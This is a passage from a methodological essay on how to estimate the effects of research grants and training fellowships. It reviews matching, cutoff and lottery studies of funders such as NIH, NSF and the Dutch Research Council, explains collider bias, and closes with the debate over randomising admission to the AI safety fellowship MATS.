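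The figure of 1.74 also depends on assuming that unrecorded factors would raise the share of variation explained by only 30%. That seems low for applicants just out of medical school, most of whom had never published anything. If references, grades and motivation would double the share explained, Oster's approximate formula gives about 0.5 instead. Selection on unrecorded factors half as strong as selection on recorded ones could then explain the whole effect on publications.

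Other checks test the choice of statistical method. Leaving out the applicants with the most extreme weights lowered the estimated gain in publications from 64% to 52%, and a stricter rule lowered it to 46%. (The paper's text describes this as a slight increase, but its table shows a decrease.) Matching 1,036 applicants exactly on medical school, graduation year and earlier publications gave a gain of 92%. The effect was also present among applicants who had no publications when they applied. These results show that the choice of method did not create the effect, but the methods all adjust for much the same information, so they would all miss the same hidden selection.

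Two further arguments are less convincing than they look. Men who stayed for three years published 106% more than non-attendees, compared with 49% more for those who stayed for two. The longer stay may not explain the difference, because mentors presumably kept the people who were doing best, as Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge. They also argue that no interviewer could have picked people for their aptitude for translational research. Even if so, interviewers could have chosen the applicants who most wanted to work in a laboratory, which would also explain why the largest increase was in basic science.

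The programme probably led some doctors into research who would otherwise have gone into practice. But the true effect could easily be half of what the study reports, and the data are not enough to determine how much smaller it is.

### Honourable mentions at the National Science Foundation

The US National Science Foundation gives graduate students three years of funding, and publishes the names of the winners and the runners-up, who receive an honorable mention. Its panels pick out roughly the top fifth of applicants, then divide them into these two groups. *Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021) compared 1,836 winners with 1,842 honorable mentions from 1995 to 2005.

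The researchers used coarsened exact matching, which sorts people into broad categories and compares only those in the same combination of categories. They first matched winners to runners-up of the same gender who had attended a similar type of college and were studying the same field at the same university. After collecting data on careers and publications, they matched again on details such as whether the student had published before applying.

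Winning raised the chance of finishing a PhD by 2.5 percentage points (standard error 0.9), from 82% among honourable mentions. It raised the chance that the first job was a postdoctoral position by 5.7 points (1.8). Over the ten years after the award, winners were on average about 0.6 papers ahead (0.09) and had more citations per paper. But the award did not increase the share whose first job was in research, which was about 86% in both groups (estimate −1.2 points, interval −3.7 to 1.3). These students were already in doctoral programmes, so there was much less room to change their careers than those of the NIH doctors.

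The adjustment leaves out nearly everything the panels used to decide. They read a research plan, a personal statement, transcripts and at least three reference letters, but the study includes none of these, nor the panels' ratings. For publications, Graddy-Reed and colleagues used difference-in-differences and point out that the two groups had parallel trends before the award. However, only about 7% of the students had published anything by then, and two students with no papers will show the same trend even if one is far more promising.

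Like the ERC study, this one excluded runners-up who won in a later year, which makes the award look better. It also excluded students with extremely high publication totals, many of whom may have been winners, which could make the award look worse. The gains in publications and citations remained among 885 students whose supervisors had supervised both winners and honourable mentions, so better supervisors do not explain them. An honourable mention carries some prestige, so the study measures the value of the money plus any extra prestige a winner gets.

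### Similarly rated proposals in Switzerland

In *The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination*, Heyard and Hottenrott (2020) had reviewers' grades, which the other two studies lacked. They studied 8,793 researchers who applied for project grants from the Swiss National Science Foundation between 2005 and 2019. They paired each funded researcher with an unfunded one in the same field and year who had similar grades and a similar probability of winning, estimated from age, gender, institution and earlier publications.

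Funded researchers published about 21% more in the following year and 17% more in the third year. Heyard and Hottenrott interpret the first figure as 1.2 extra articles, but it is a ratio on a logarithmic scale. A separate regression, which allows for stable differences between researchers, also gives a 21% increase, from 4.6 to 5.6 articles a year. One extra article a year is about five times what Jacob and Lefgren found for the R01. Heyard and Hottenrott attribute the difference partly to their comparison group, because the Swiss foundation funds most competitive research in the country and they could identify people who really had no project grant. However, a rejected applicant who soon wins another grant leaves the comparison group, so the study compares having a grant with having none, whereas a cutoff study compares winning with whatever happens after a rejection.

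Heyard and Hottenrott also matched on the average grade of all of a researcher's proposals over four years, not on the grade of the proposal in question, so two people with the same average may have submitted proposals of very different quality that year. Highly graded researchers without funding were scarce, so the matching reused some of them many times, about a tenth of them more than 160 times each. The data also omit industry funding, family circumstances and administrative duties, all of which could affect both applications and publications.

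Heyard and Hottenrott compare their method to regression discontinuity and prefer it because it covers all funded researchers rather than just those near a threshold. The resemblance is limited, because in a cutoff study the cutoff explains why one applicant won and another did not. When two researchers have the same grade and only one gets the money, something else must have made the difference. The comparison is fair if the budget was tighter in one round, but biased if the committee saw more promise in one of them.

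### When adjustment is the better choice

Adjustment has two advantages. It can estimate the average effect on everyone who took part, provided some rejected applicants had equally good records, and it uses every finalist instead of only those near a cutoff. For a small programme, the second advantage can outweigh a good deal of bias. Suppose a fellowship has 100 participants and 100 rejected finalists, and about half of them end up in research. An adjusted comparison has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If a cutoff study needs four times as many people for the same precision, its standard error with these applicants is about 14 points. The adjusted estimate will then typically be closer to the truth, taking bias and chance error together, as long as hidden selection biases it by less than about 12 points. With 100 times as many applicants, the cutoff study is better once the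 bias exceeds 1.2 points, because a larger sample reduces chance error but not the bias from hidden selection.

Readers cannot tell how large the bias in an adjusted estimate is, because the confidence interval does not include it. The interval may be narrow and still miss the true effect. In a cutoff study, the interval reflects most of the uncertainty, and the analyst can test whether applicants on the two sides of the cutoff were similar on characteristics that the adjustment did not make similar. An adjusted estimate from a small fellowship should therefore come with a calculation, like the one above for keen applicants, of how much hidden selection would account for the whole estimated effect.

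Programmes can make the method more credible by keeping the information their selectors saw. Azoulay and colleagues would have liked to have the interview notes. A rating of each candidate's interest in research, recorded before the decision, would have removed much of the doubt about their study. But if the records fully explained every decision, applicants with identical records would all have received the same answer, and there would be nobody to compare. The method needs some decisions to have depended on things unrelated to the applicants' prospects, such as how many places a laboratory had that year.

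## What rejected applicants do next and how it can mislead

Narrow winners and near misses who were alike when the decision was made can be hard to compare ten years later, because rejection changes what people do next and some rejected applicants disappear from the records researchers use to measure success. Two well-known studies reached nearly opposite conclusions about early rejection. One found that it held people back, while the other found that those who persisted seemed to become better scientists.

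### Later funding after a Dutch early-career grant

The Veni grant, worth €250,000, goes to researchers in the Netherlands who have recently finished a doctorate. The Dutch Research Council awards it strictly in order of evaluation score, so the design is sharp. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked applicants who missed out. (The Matthew effect, named after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, is sociologists' term for early success that leads to later success.)

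About 26% of the narrow winners later won a Vidi, the council's mid-career grant of up to €800,000, compared with 10% of the near misses. As with a placebo cutoff, it is reassuring that no other pair of neighbouring ranks differed significantly. Over eight years the narrow winners received about €180,000 more than the near misses from four large Dutch and European schemes, not counting the Veni itself. By 2018, 10 to 16 years after the decision, 28% of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the near misses. But publications, citations and the h-index did not jump at the cutoff. Bol and colleagues suspect that later reviewers gave credit for the earlier award, although they accept that the Veni may also have given winners time to write better proposals.

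Part of the gap arose because only 40% of near misses applied for a Vidi, compared with 59% of narrow winners. Dividing the share who won by the share who applied gives success rates of 25% for near misses and 44% for narrow winners. If near misses had applied as often as narrow winners but still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a Vidi. By this calculation, their lower application rate explains 30% of the gap. If instead narrow winners had applied only as often as near misses, the share of them who won a Vidi would have fallen from 26% to 18%, which suggests that the difference in application rates explains about half of the gap.

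The two success rates are harder to interpret than the overall figures because people chose whether to apply for a Vidi. If the near misses who didn't apply were mostly the weaker ones, the 25% comes from an unusually strong group, and the true advantage of having won a Veni is larger than the gap between the two rates. The comparison of 26% with 10% avoids this problem because it includes everyone who had applied for a Veni and counts those who never applied for a Vidi as not winning one.

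### Benefits of winning and costs of losing

Bol and colleagues found that the near misses applied less because they chose not to compete, not because they had left academia or moved abroad. They may have been discouraged or lacked the resources to prepare a strong application.

Some of the gap may therefore come from harm to the losers, since a cutoff comparison does not show how either group would have done without the programme. Suppose that without the Veni, 50% of both groups would have applied for a Vidi. Winning would then have raised the application rate by 9 percentage points and losing would have lowered it by 10, so harm to the losers would account for just over half of the 19-point gap. The true figure is unknown because nobody has observed Dutch science without the Veni.

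The same thing could happen with a fellowship. If rejected applicants decide they are not good enough for the field and leave it, the fellowship looks more effective than it is. A programme that encourages near-miss applicants to persist will reduce its own measured effect while doing more good. Bol and colleagues recommend telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came to the threshold, which costs almost nothing.

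### NIH applicants who stayed after a rejection

Wang, Jones and Wang reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019). They compared 561 scientists who narrowly won an NIH R01 grant with 623 who narrowly missed one. All had applied between 1990 and 2005, within three years of their first R01 application, and scored within 5 points of the cutoff. Before applying, the two groups were similar on ten characteristics, including publications and citations.

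Wang and colleagues counted scientists as active if they applied for or received an NIH grant after the period being measured. The active share was 11.2 percentage points lower among near misses one year after the decision and 11.8 points lower after seven years. Using a fuzzy design, they similarly found that a near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by 12.6 points over ten years. As with the F32 applicants, leaving NIH did not necessarily mean leaving research.

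Among applicants who stayed active, near misses published about as many papers as narrow winners over the next ten years, but the near misses' papers had more impact. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were "hits", meaning they were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the winners. Near misses' papers also averaged 32.3 citations, compared with 27.0 for winners' papers. In the fuzzy design, a near miss raised the hit rate by an estimated 6.1 percentage points (p = 0.041).

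The simple comparison of hit rates gives p-values below 0.001, but these overstate the strength of the evidence because the test treats each paper as a separate observation, and papers by the same scientist tend to do similarly well. In a per-person comparison, near misses who stayed active had about 2 more hit papers (19%) in ten years, and this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.107).

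The results also do not show that near misses did better as a group. The increase of 2 hit papers, or 19%, implies that active narrow winners averaged about 10.4 hit papers and active near misses about 12.4. If 80% of narrow winners and 68% of near misses stayed active, and those who left NIH published no hit papers, a hundred narrow winners would have produced about 830 hit papers and a hundred near misses about 840. The higher average among near misses who stayed would only just offset the greater share who left.

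Wang and colleagues tested whether near misses did better because rejection drove out the weaker scientists among them. In a procedure they call conservative removal, they deleted the narrow winners with the fewest hit papers and the most papers overall until the same share of each group remained. This artificially raised the winners' hit rate, but the near misses were still ahead. The researchers concluded that this screening effect could not explain the whole difference and that some people probably benefit from a setback. They also looked for a mechanism, but near misses did not write more novel papers, find more distinguished co-authors or change institutions more often, and a weak tendency to work on popular topics did not account for the gap. The remaining explanations, such as greater effort, are hard to observe. The failure to find a mechanism is also what one would expect if the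 effect were not real.

### How reapplication can make rejection look helpful

Collider bias is a false association created by studying only people who passed a later filter. It arises when passing the filter depends both on the decision under study and on either the outcome or something that predicts it. Here the filter is whether a scientist applies again, which is less likely after a rejection and more likely if their research is successful.

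The table below shows invented data for 12 near misses and 12 narrow winners. In this example, the grant has no effect on research, so later impact is the same in both groups. Near misses apply again only if their research has gone very well since the rejection. Half of the winners apply again, regardless of how their research has gone.

| Later impact | Near misses | Near misses who reapply | Narrow winners | Narrow winners who reapply |
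|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (score 10) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Medium (score 6) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Low (score 2) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Average score | 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

Among applicants who reapply, near misses have an average impact score of 10, compared with 6 for winners. Rejection therefore appears to have raised impact by 4 points, although it has not changed anyone's research.

A cutoff design does not prevent this, because it makes the groups comparable at the time of the decision and the filter comes later. Schneider (2020), who examines the problem in economic history, finds that quasi-random designs can rarely overcome collider bias. Even a randomised trial is vulnerable. In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, Lee (2008) tries to measure how the Job Corps training programme affected wages. Applicants had been randomly assigned, but only people with jobs have wages, and the training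 changed who had a job.

Checking earlier records may not reveal the bias either. Wang and colleagues found that the near misses and winners who stayed active had similar records before the decision, and took this as a sign that screening was modest. But near misses may have stayed because the papers they wrote after the rejection did well, which is partly luck. In that case, their earlier records could have been quite ordinary.

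### Why conservative removal may not cure the bias

In the invented table, six winners reapply but only four near misses do, so conservative removal deletes the two weakest winners. The remaining four have scores of 10, 10, 6 and 6, which average 8. Near misses still appear to be 2 points ahead, even though the true effect is zero.

The procedure fails here because two of the high-impact winners never reapplied, and deleting weak winners cannot add them back to the comparison. If all four high-impact winners and two of the medium ones had reapplied, deleting the two weakest would have left an average of 10 and removed the false gap.

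Conservative removal is closely related to a method Lee developed for the Job Corps. When training raises the number of people in work, his method removes the excess workers from the top or the bottom of the trainees' wage distribution, which gives the lowest and highest effects consistent with the data. *Lee Bounds with Multilayered Sample Selection* (2024) describes the result as an effect on the "always-employed", people who would have had a job with or without the training. The bounds can be very tight. At week 90 they put the effect on wages between 4.2% and 4.3%, even though wages were missing for about 54% of the sample, presumably because employment was then almost equal in the two groups.

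But the method depends on an assumption called monotonicity, that the treatment affects everyone's chance of passing the filter in the same direction. For grants, this means that anyone who would apply again after a rejection would also apply again after winning. If that is true and the two groups were alike at the start, a gap that survives conservative removal is good evidence of a real benefit. The invented table violates the assumption because every high-impact near miss reapplies but only half of the high-impact winners do.

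Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, simulated a more extreme violation. In their simulation, funding has no effect on citations, and a random 20% of funded applicants reapply, while only the most cited 10% of unfunded applicants do. If impact is normally distributed, the unfunded reapplicants average about 1.75 standard deviations higher than the funded ones. Removing the weaker half of the funded reapplicants still leaves the unfunded group with a false lead of nearly 1 standard deviation.

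Real applicants probably violate monotonicity less severely. Still, a scientist with a grant has less need of another, and success may lead to a job abroad or in a company. The monotonicity assumption is more plausible for the NIH study than for the simulation, because Wang and colleagues counted any later NIH application or award as activity. But it cannot be verified, because nobody can observe what a winner would have done if rejected.

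### The same questions at six funders

Traag and colleagues also tested both findings on real data, using 109,624 applications to fourteen programmes run by six funders in Canada, the United Kingdom, Austria and Luxembourg. (Their paper calls narrow winners "near-miss" applicants and near misses "near-hit" applicants, the reverse of the usual meaning.)

Among all early-career applicants, 26% of those who received funding later won a larger or more senior grant from the same funder, compared with 15% of those who did not. Traag and colleagues then compared only the five funded and five unfunded applications closest to the funding line in each competition. In this group of 1,699, the figures were 20% and 18%. Using unrounded figures, they estimated the effect at about 3 percentage points, so narrowing the comparison removed roughly three-quarters of the original 11-point gap.

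This is the clearest measured case of selection inflating a raw comparison, because the funders and the outcome stay the same and only the distance from the funding line changes. An evaluator with only the first pair of figures would have estimated the effect of early grants at almost four times the effect found near the line. Some of the difference could be real, since grants may help stronger applicants more, but that probably doesn't explain most of it.

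The smaller estimate is uncertain. Traag and colleagues report a p-value of 0.087, by which they mean the estimated probability that the true difference is zero or negative. An ordinary calculation from the same numbers gives a 95% interval from about −1 to 6 points, even though the study had far more people near the line than a small fellowship could provide. They also compared funded and unfunded applicants rather than those who scored above and below a cutoff, so any panel discretion near the line could still favour the funded group. The two groups did have similar ages and earlier records, which is reassuring.

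Results varied widely between funders. Near the funding line in Luxembourg, 46% of funded and 14% of unfunded applicants later won a grant. At the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, 38% of funded and 50% of unfunded applicants did, but the difference was not significant. *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science funding holds true*, an announcement from the Research on Research Institute, which led the work, reports evidence of the effect across all funders, which overstates the results near the line. Traag and colleagues suggest that Luxembourg's culture of encouraging follow-up applications may have widened its gap, and that Canada's bridge grants for highly ranked but unfunded applicants may have narrowed its own. They also tracked later grants only at the same funder, so near-miss applicants who won grants elsewhere were counted as unsuccessful.

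### Modelling quality that nobody observes

To include applicants far from the funding line, Traag and colleagues built a statistical model in which each applicant has a hidden level of quality that tends to raise both review scores and citations. Review scores influence funding, and quality and earlier funding both affect how soon someone applies again. The researchers infer quality from the scores and citations, then estimate how funding affects applicants of equal quality.

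For an applicant of average inferred quality, the modelled chance of having applied again after five years is 36% with early funding and 29% without it. This pattern held under a range of assumptions and for nearly every funder. Funding did not reliably improve later review scores. Earlier winners therefore seem to have an advantage mostly because they apply more, whereas in the Dutch data winners also succeeded more often when they applied.

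The model's weakness is that the researchers have to assume how closely citations and scores follow quality. This assumption hardly affects the result for applications, but it determines whether early funding appears to raise or lower later citations. The estimated effect on citations is positive under the main assumptions but negative if citations follow quality more closely. The model therefore cannot show whether rejection improves people's work.

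### What remains of the setback finding

Traag and colleagues compared applicants who had narrowly won early funding with those who had narrowly missed it, measuring each person's citations relative to the average for papers of the same field and year. Among people who applied again five years later, those who had narrowly missed scored 6.35 in the years between the two applications, and those who had narrowly won scored 3.90, so near-miss applicants again appeared to benefit from the setback. But when the researchers included everyone near the funding cutoff, whether or not they applied again, papers published after the first decision showed no significant difference between the groups, a pattern that collider bias would produce.

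The effect was also fragile. With ten years between applications instead of five, it did not appear at any funder. One public review of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* notes that the five-year result seems to come from a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund.

None of this directly refutes the NIH result. NIH was not among the six funders, and average citations are a different measure from the share of hit papers. The replication required a new application exactly five years later, which is a narrower filter than remaining active at NIH in any way, so its collider bias could easily be worse than the original's. Wang and colleagues may have found a real benefit for some people, but their per-person results are statistically weak, and selection is a simpler explanation that fits both sets of data.

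Their finding on attrition is much more secure, because it covers everyone who was near the cutoff at the start. The near misses who stayed active still did at least as well as the winners who stayed active, so a committee has little reason to hold an earlier narrow rejection against someone who applies again, but this does not mean that the rejection helped them.

### Following everyone from the decision date

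Evaluators should fix the list of people and the outcome at the date of the decision, then follow everyone on the list, including those who leave. If the outcome is working in research two years after the decision, for example, both groups are measured from the same day. If an evaluator measures fellows a year after a one-year fellowship ends and near misses a year after their rejection, the fellows have had an extra year to find a job.

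The outcome also has to be defined for every applicant. Average citations per paper is undefined for someone who has published nothing, so comparing it leaves out people who left research. The replication has this limitation even when its sample includes everyone near the cutoff. The number of highly cited papers is a better outcome because someone with no papers counts as zero.

Researchers often break the rule for understandable reasons. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) studied applicants to the UK's Medical Research Council who had reached the final stage. It found that winners later received more research income but had no overall gain in papers or citations. To get a cleaner comparison, it dropped 45 of the 451 unsuccessful applicants because they had won an early-career award elsewhere. If 60% of those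 45 later won a large grant, compared with 20% of the other rejected applicants, dropping them would lower the rejected group's success rate from 24% to 20% and add 4 percentage points to the apparent benefit of the award. These 45 people belong in the comparison, as do the later winners whom the ERC study removed.

People who leave a field are harder to trace than those who stay, and rejected applicants are usually harder to trace than alumni. Few evaluators can search as thoroughly as Azoulay and colleagues did for the NIH doctors. When some people remain missing, an evaluator can still calculate how much they could change the result. Suppose 30 of 50 fellows work in research, and the evaluator finds 40 of 50 near misses, 20 of whom work in research. Among the people found, the fellowship appears to add 10 percentage points to the share working in research. The difference would be 20 points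 if all ten missing people had left research, and zero if all ten were still in it.

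## Randomised admission as a check

Following everyone from the date of the decision is only a fair comparison if the two groups were alike on that date, which cutoff studies and adjusted comparisons have to assume. If a fellowship instead draws lots among the applicants it considers good enough, nobody has to assume it. In the earlier notation,

E[Y0 | drawn] = E[Y0 | not drawn]

so the selection term is zero on average. This covers motivation, interview performance and anything else that nobody wrote down. One group can still be stronger by luck, but the confidence interval allows for that.

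An estimate from a lottery applies to everyone who entered it, not only to people at the cutoff. A lottery also needs far fewer people than a cutoff study for the same precision. However, losing may still discourage people, winners may still take jobs that losers would otherwise have had, and losers may still be harder to trace.

### Two kinds of lottery

The simplest form of randomised admission is a lottery among all applicants above a quality bar. The alternative is to admit the strongest applicants automatically, reject the weakest, and draw lots only among those in a band around the cutoff. The table compares the two designs for an invented fellowship with 400 applicants and 100 places. In this example, scores are normally distributed, and about half of the people in the lottery later work in research.

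| | Strict ranking | Lottery above a bar | Lottery in a band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted automatically | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Entered in the lottery | 0 | 200 | 60 |
| Places drawn by lot | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Fellows' average score, in standard deviations above the average applicant | 1.27 | 0.80 | 1.24 |
| Standard error of the estimated effect | no lottery | 7 points | 13 points |

The band lottery barely lowers the cohort's average score, because it only swaps applicants with similar scores. But its estimate of the fellowship's effect is much less precise and doesn't cover the 70 strongest fellows.

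The comparison must exclude fellows who were admitted automatically. Suppose 70 fellows are admitted automatically and 30 by lottery, and that 80% of the automatic admits, 50% of the lottery winners and 40% of the lottery losers go on to work in research. The effect for applicants in the lottery band is then 10 percentage points. Comparing all 100 fellows with the lottery losers would give 71% against 40%, and most of that 31-point gap would be due to selection.

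A programme can also give better applicants better odds, say two in three for the upper half of the band and one in three for the lower half. The analyst then compares winners with losers within each half, or weights people by the inverse of their chances, as in the study of NIH doctors. Unlike in that study, the programme sets the probabilities, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate them from incomplete records. If everyone in the band has even odds instead, the chance of admission jumps by 50 percentage points at each edge of the band, so the analyst can also make a fuzzy cutoff comparison there.

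### A trial of selective summer programmes

*STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2022) reports a trial that combined a lottery with guaranteed places for the strongest applicants. (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The journal version appeared in 2026 as *Diversifying the STEM Pipeline*.) An elite technical university in the northeastern United States offered three free programmes to students about to start their last year of high school: six weeks of classes on campus, a single week on campus, and six months of online work with a five-day visit.

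More than 2,000 students applied each year. After a first screen, a committee rated the remaining 600 to 750 on academic preparation and on need, which included belonging to a group underrepresented in science. The trial sampled 2,084 students over the summers of 2014 to 2016, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation*.

The university wanted every top-ranked applicant to get a place, so in 2015 and 2016 it drew lots to decide which of the three programmes each would attend. Lower-ranked students entered a separate draw for the online programme or no programme. The 2014 design had three groups instead of two, and the university also gave a few students guaranteed places to improve geographic balance. Cohodes and colleagues left those students out.

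The drawback is that no top-ranked student was in the control group in the later years. To estimate what the six-week programme did for such students, the researchers had to add two comparisons:

six weeks vs nothing = (six weeks vs online) + (online vs nothing)

The first term comes from the draw among top-ranked students, and the second comes only from the draw among lower-ranked students. Adding them assumes that the online programme helps both groups equally. If it helped top-ranked students less, perhaps because more of them were heading for good universities anyway, the sum would be too high. Cohodes and colleagues checked whether the effect varied with rating and found little evidence that such variation explained their results.

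In the control group, 88% of students went straight to a four-year college, and the programmes raised this by only 1 to 4 percentage points, which was not significant. The programmes had a much larger effect on where students enrolled. Enrolment at elite institutions rose by 13 to 16 points for the two residential programmes and by 9 points for the online one. About 6% of the control group enrolled at the host university, and an offer of a place on the six-week programme raised this by 15 to 17 points.

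Six years after high school, 77% of the control group had a bachelor's degree. The one-week programme raised this share by about 9 points, the online programme by 4 and the six-week programme by about 2, though the last increase was not significant. The share with a STEM degree was 52% in the control group, 64% in each of the residential programmes and 55% in the online programme, where the increase was not significant.

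That 12-point gain in STEM degrees depends on the addition above. Roughly 3 of the points come from comparing the online programme with nothing, and the other 9 from comparing the residential programmes with the online one. Cohodes and colleagues also simulated the lottery 1,000 times to see how large a gap luck alone would produce. By that test, neither residential programme did significantly better than the online one on the outcomes they examined. The combined estimate is significant and probably right, but calling it "randomised" overstates how purely experimental it is.

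Of the students offered a place, 87% accepted for the six-week programme, 85% for the one-week programme and 77% for the online one. Nobody in the control group got in. The first stage was therefore 77 to 87 points, far larger than the 34 points at the F32 cutoff. Dividing the 12-point effect of being offered a place on the six-week programme by 0.87 gives an effect of about 14 points for those who accepted.

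The trial was also a check on an earlier estimate. In 2018 Robles studied previous cohorts of the six-week programme, adjusting for applicants' backgrounds, and found that it raised enrolment at the host university, graduation and STEM degrees. The trial confirmed the effects on enrolment and STEM degrees, but found only the small, uncertain increase of about 2 points in graduation. Adjusting for background therefore gave broadly correct results in this case, though the two studies covered different years.

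The main results come from college records, which cover almost everyone. Surveys of the participants would have been a worse measure of the programmes' effects. At the end of the summer, 93% of each group planned to major in a STEM subject, so the programmes did not work by inspiring people. Cohodes and colleagues think they worked mainly by teaching students how to apply to better colleges. The first of their longer surveys also reached 85 to 90% of the students with offers but only 65% of the control group.

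### What research funders have learned

In 2013, New Zealand's Health Research Council began awarding some grants by lottery among applications that had passed peer review. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, treated the lottery as a randomised trial and followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Those who won published 5% fewer papers than those who lost (interval from 33% fewer to 39% more), and their citations were 6% higher (interval from 21% lower to 43% higher).

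Researchers at HERC, a health economics centre in Oxford, describe the result as inconclusive but useful as a proof of concept. That seems fair, since the interval for publications easily includes the 20% gain that Jacob and Lefgren estimated for the F32. A lottery removes selection bias, but a sample of 88 people is too small for a precise estimate. The same team is now working with the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences and has a larger scheme.

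The British Academy gives its Small Research Grants at random to applicants whom its fellows judge to be above a quality threshold. It introduced the lottery for simplicity and to reduce assessors' work, not to measure the effect of the grants. The clearest result so far is a change in who applies. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* reports that, after four rounds, non-white researchers' share of applications had risen from 25% to 35%, and their share of awards from 19% to 34%. Hetan Shah, the academy's chief executive, had not expected the lottery to change who applied and thinks it sent a signal to people who might not have applied before.

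Based on these figures, the change in the applicant pool alone would have raised non-white applicants' share of awards from 19% to about 27% if their chances relative to white applicants had stayed the same. More equal chances would account for the rest of the increase. This estimate is rough, and it compares different years, so other changes could have contributed.

A lottery that changes who applies also changes what a later evaluation estimates. One analysis of the British Academy scheme found that about 500 more people applied each year once the lottery began. A grant may affect these additional applicants differently from the people who used to apply. A fellowship that announced a lottery might also attract more applicants, and would have to screen them all.

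The UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) uses the band version, drawing lots only among applications near its funding line. Its own analysis, NERC (2025), found slightly less bias than in the previous schemes, but the difference depended heavily on the outcome of that particular draw. A small effect is to be expected because reviewers still decide which applications are in the band. The more certain benefit is that panels no longer spend time ranking nearly equal applications.

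One German funder tried holding the lottery before peer review. Applicants submitted an outline of at most 1,500 characters, and Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025) reports that women's chance of success rose by almost a quarter. This order is less useful for measuring the effect of an award, because some applicants who win the draw then fail the review, so winning changes their chance of funding by less. The Austrian Science Fund holds the draw after review for high-risk projects. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research*, an international jury first picks the fundable proposals, and the scheme has run since 2019, which is long enough to start comparing winners with losers.

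Applicants' opinions matter if a lottery is to last. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed people who had applied to the New Zealand scheme. Support was higher among those who had won, as Campus Morning Mail's *Research life's a lottery* notes, so some of it may reflect having won rather than principle. Several respondents liked a lottery best when the funder first removes ineligible applications and funds the outstanding ones outright, which amounts to a band lottery.

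### Two early rationality programmes

The closest precedents to AI safety fellowships are short courses in reasoning, run by people from the same community. In 2011 the organisers of a rationality camp with 25 places discussed randomising admission but decided to take the 25 people they most wanted. Their controls were applicants who had passed the first screen but failed the last one. One organiser acknowledged that the groups differed, since younger applicants had fewer accomplishments and were less likely to get in, although they probably had more room to grow. The organisers also recorded which rejected applicants had come closest to admission, to check whether these people resembled the participants or the other controls. This was a rudimentary near-miss comparison, although with 25 places it could involve only a few people.

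In 2012, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that began under the auspices of the AI safety organisation MIRI, randomised admission for at least some applicants. *Why CFAR?* (2013), a fundraising appeal, reports 15 people admitted and 17 controls. CFAR surveyed both groups before the workshops and again about a year later, and asked their friends to fill in surveys about them. It also surveyed other participants and readers of the website Less Wrong, but neither group was randomised.

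The 2013 appeal reported no visible rise in income, happiness or exercise, but warned that only a very large effect on income would have shown up. Emotional stability (p = .002) and self-efficacy, the belief that one can solve one's problems (p = .007), improved significantly on short personality measures. The appeal also mentioned a larger number of negative results and said the details would follow soon.

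Two years later, CFAR had still not posted the details. A member of the comparison group complained that this made him trust CFAR's newer data less. A staff member replied that the study had been underpowered and had not seemed informative enough to write up. The staff member called not writing it up a mistake and again promised to post the numbers. No full report seems to have followed. Meanwhile, CFAR's website had advertised its randomised trials as groundbreaking, a claim that another staff member withdrew when a reader objected.

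The two positive results are weak evidence. In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys (2015) points out that a small sample and a long list of outcomes make false positives more likely and inflate the estimates that turn out significant. His survey of 135 later participants found that, a year after the workshop, emotional stability had risen by 0.13 standard deviations and self-efficacy by 0.16. If people's answers fluctuated as much in 2012 as they did in his survey, a p-value of .002 with 32 people would require a difference in emotional stability of about 0.65 standard deviations, five times the increase he found. Because the later survey had no control group, even the smaller increases might have happened without the workshop.

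CFAR repeatedly said it would run another randomised round, but Keys explains that it would have been expensive to find people who wanted to attend and then keep them away for a year. CFAR charged $3,900 for a workshop and could not count on filling more of them. A fellowship such as MATS, by contrast, turns away most applicants whether or not anyone studies them.

### The argument over randomising MATS places

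In 2026 an audit of AI safety training programmes prompted a public discussion about whether MATS should try randomised admission, as CFAR had. One participant proposed that MATS randomise entry among its best applicants for a single round. Ryan Kidd of MATS raised three objections.

The first was that even marginally worse fellows could do serious harm by wasting the best mentors' time. Kidd expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so he thinks every cohort counts. The second was that MATS does not control admission. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and Kidd considers strong mentors much rarer than strong fellows. Top mentors want only the best people, and MATS cannot make them accept anyone else. Finally, he argued that the wait for results would be long, because the most important ones, such as new organisations or influential research, take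 6 to 18 months to appear after the programme.

The replies concentrated on the first objection. One commenter guessed that if a programme has n places, the order of its best 2n applicants is mostly noise, so a draw among them would do little harm. Others thought the differences between first-choice and second-choice candidates could be large. Some also found it unfair that the best applicant might lose a place through bad luck. One response was that a programme can announce the rules, and its doubts about its own rankings, before anyone applies. It could even give the losers a certificate saying they had qualified for the draw.

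In response to concerns about delay, supporters argued that one round would be enough and that following people for three to five years is normal in global health research. They also expected a trial to show how the programme helps as well as whether it does. For example, the programme might get people hired sooner without getting them better jobs. But if Kidd is right about how little time remains, results that take five years would be of little use, and even results that take 18 months could only improve the later cohorts.

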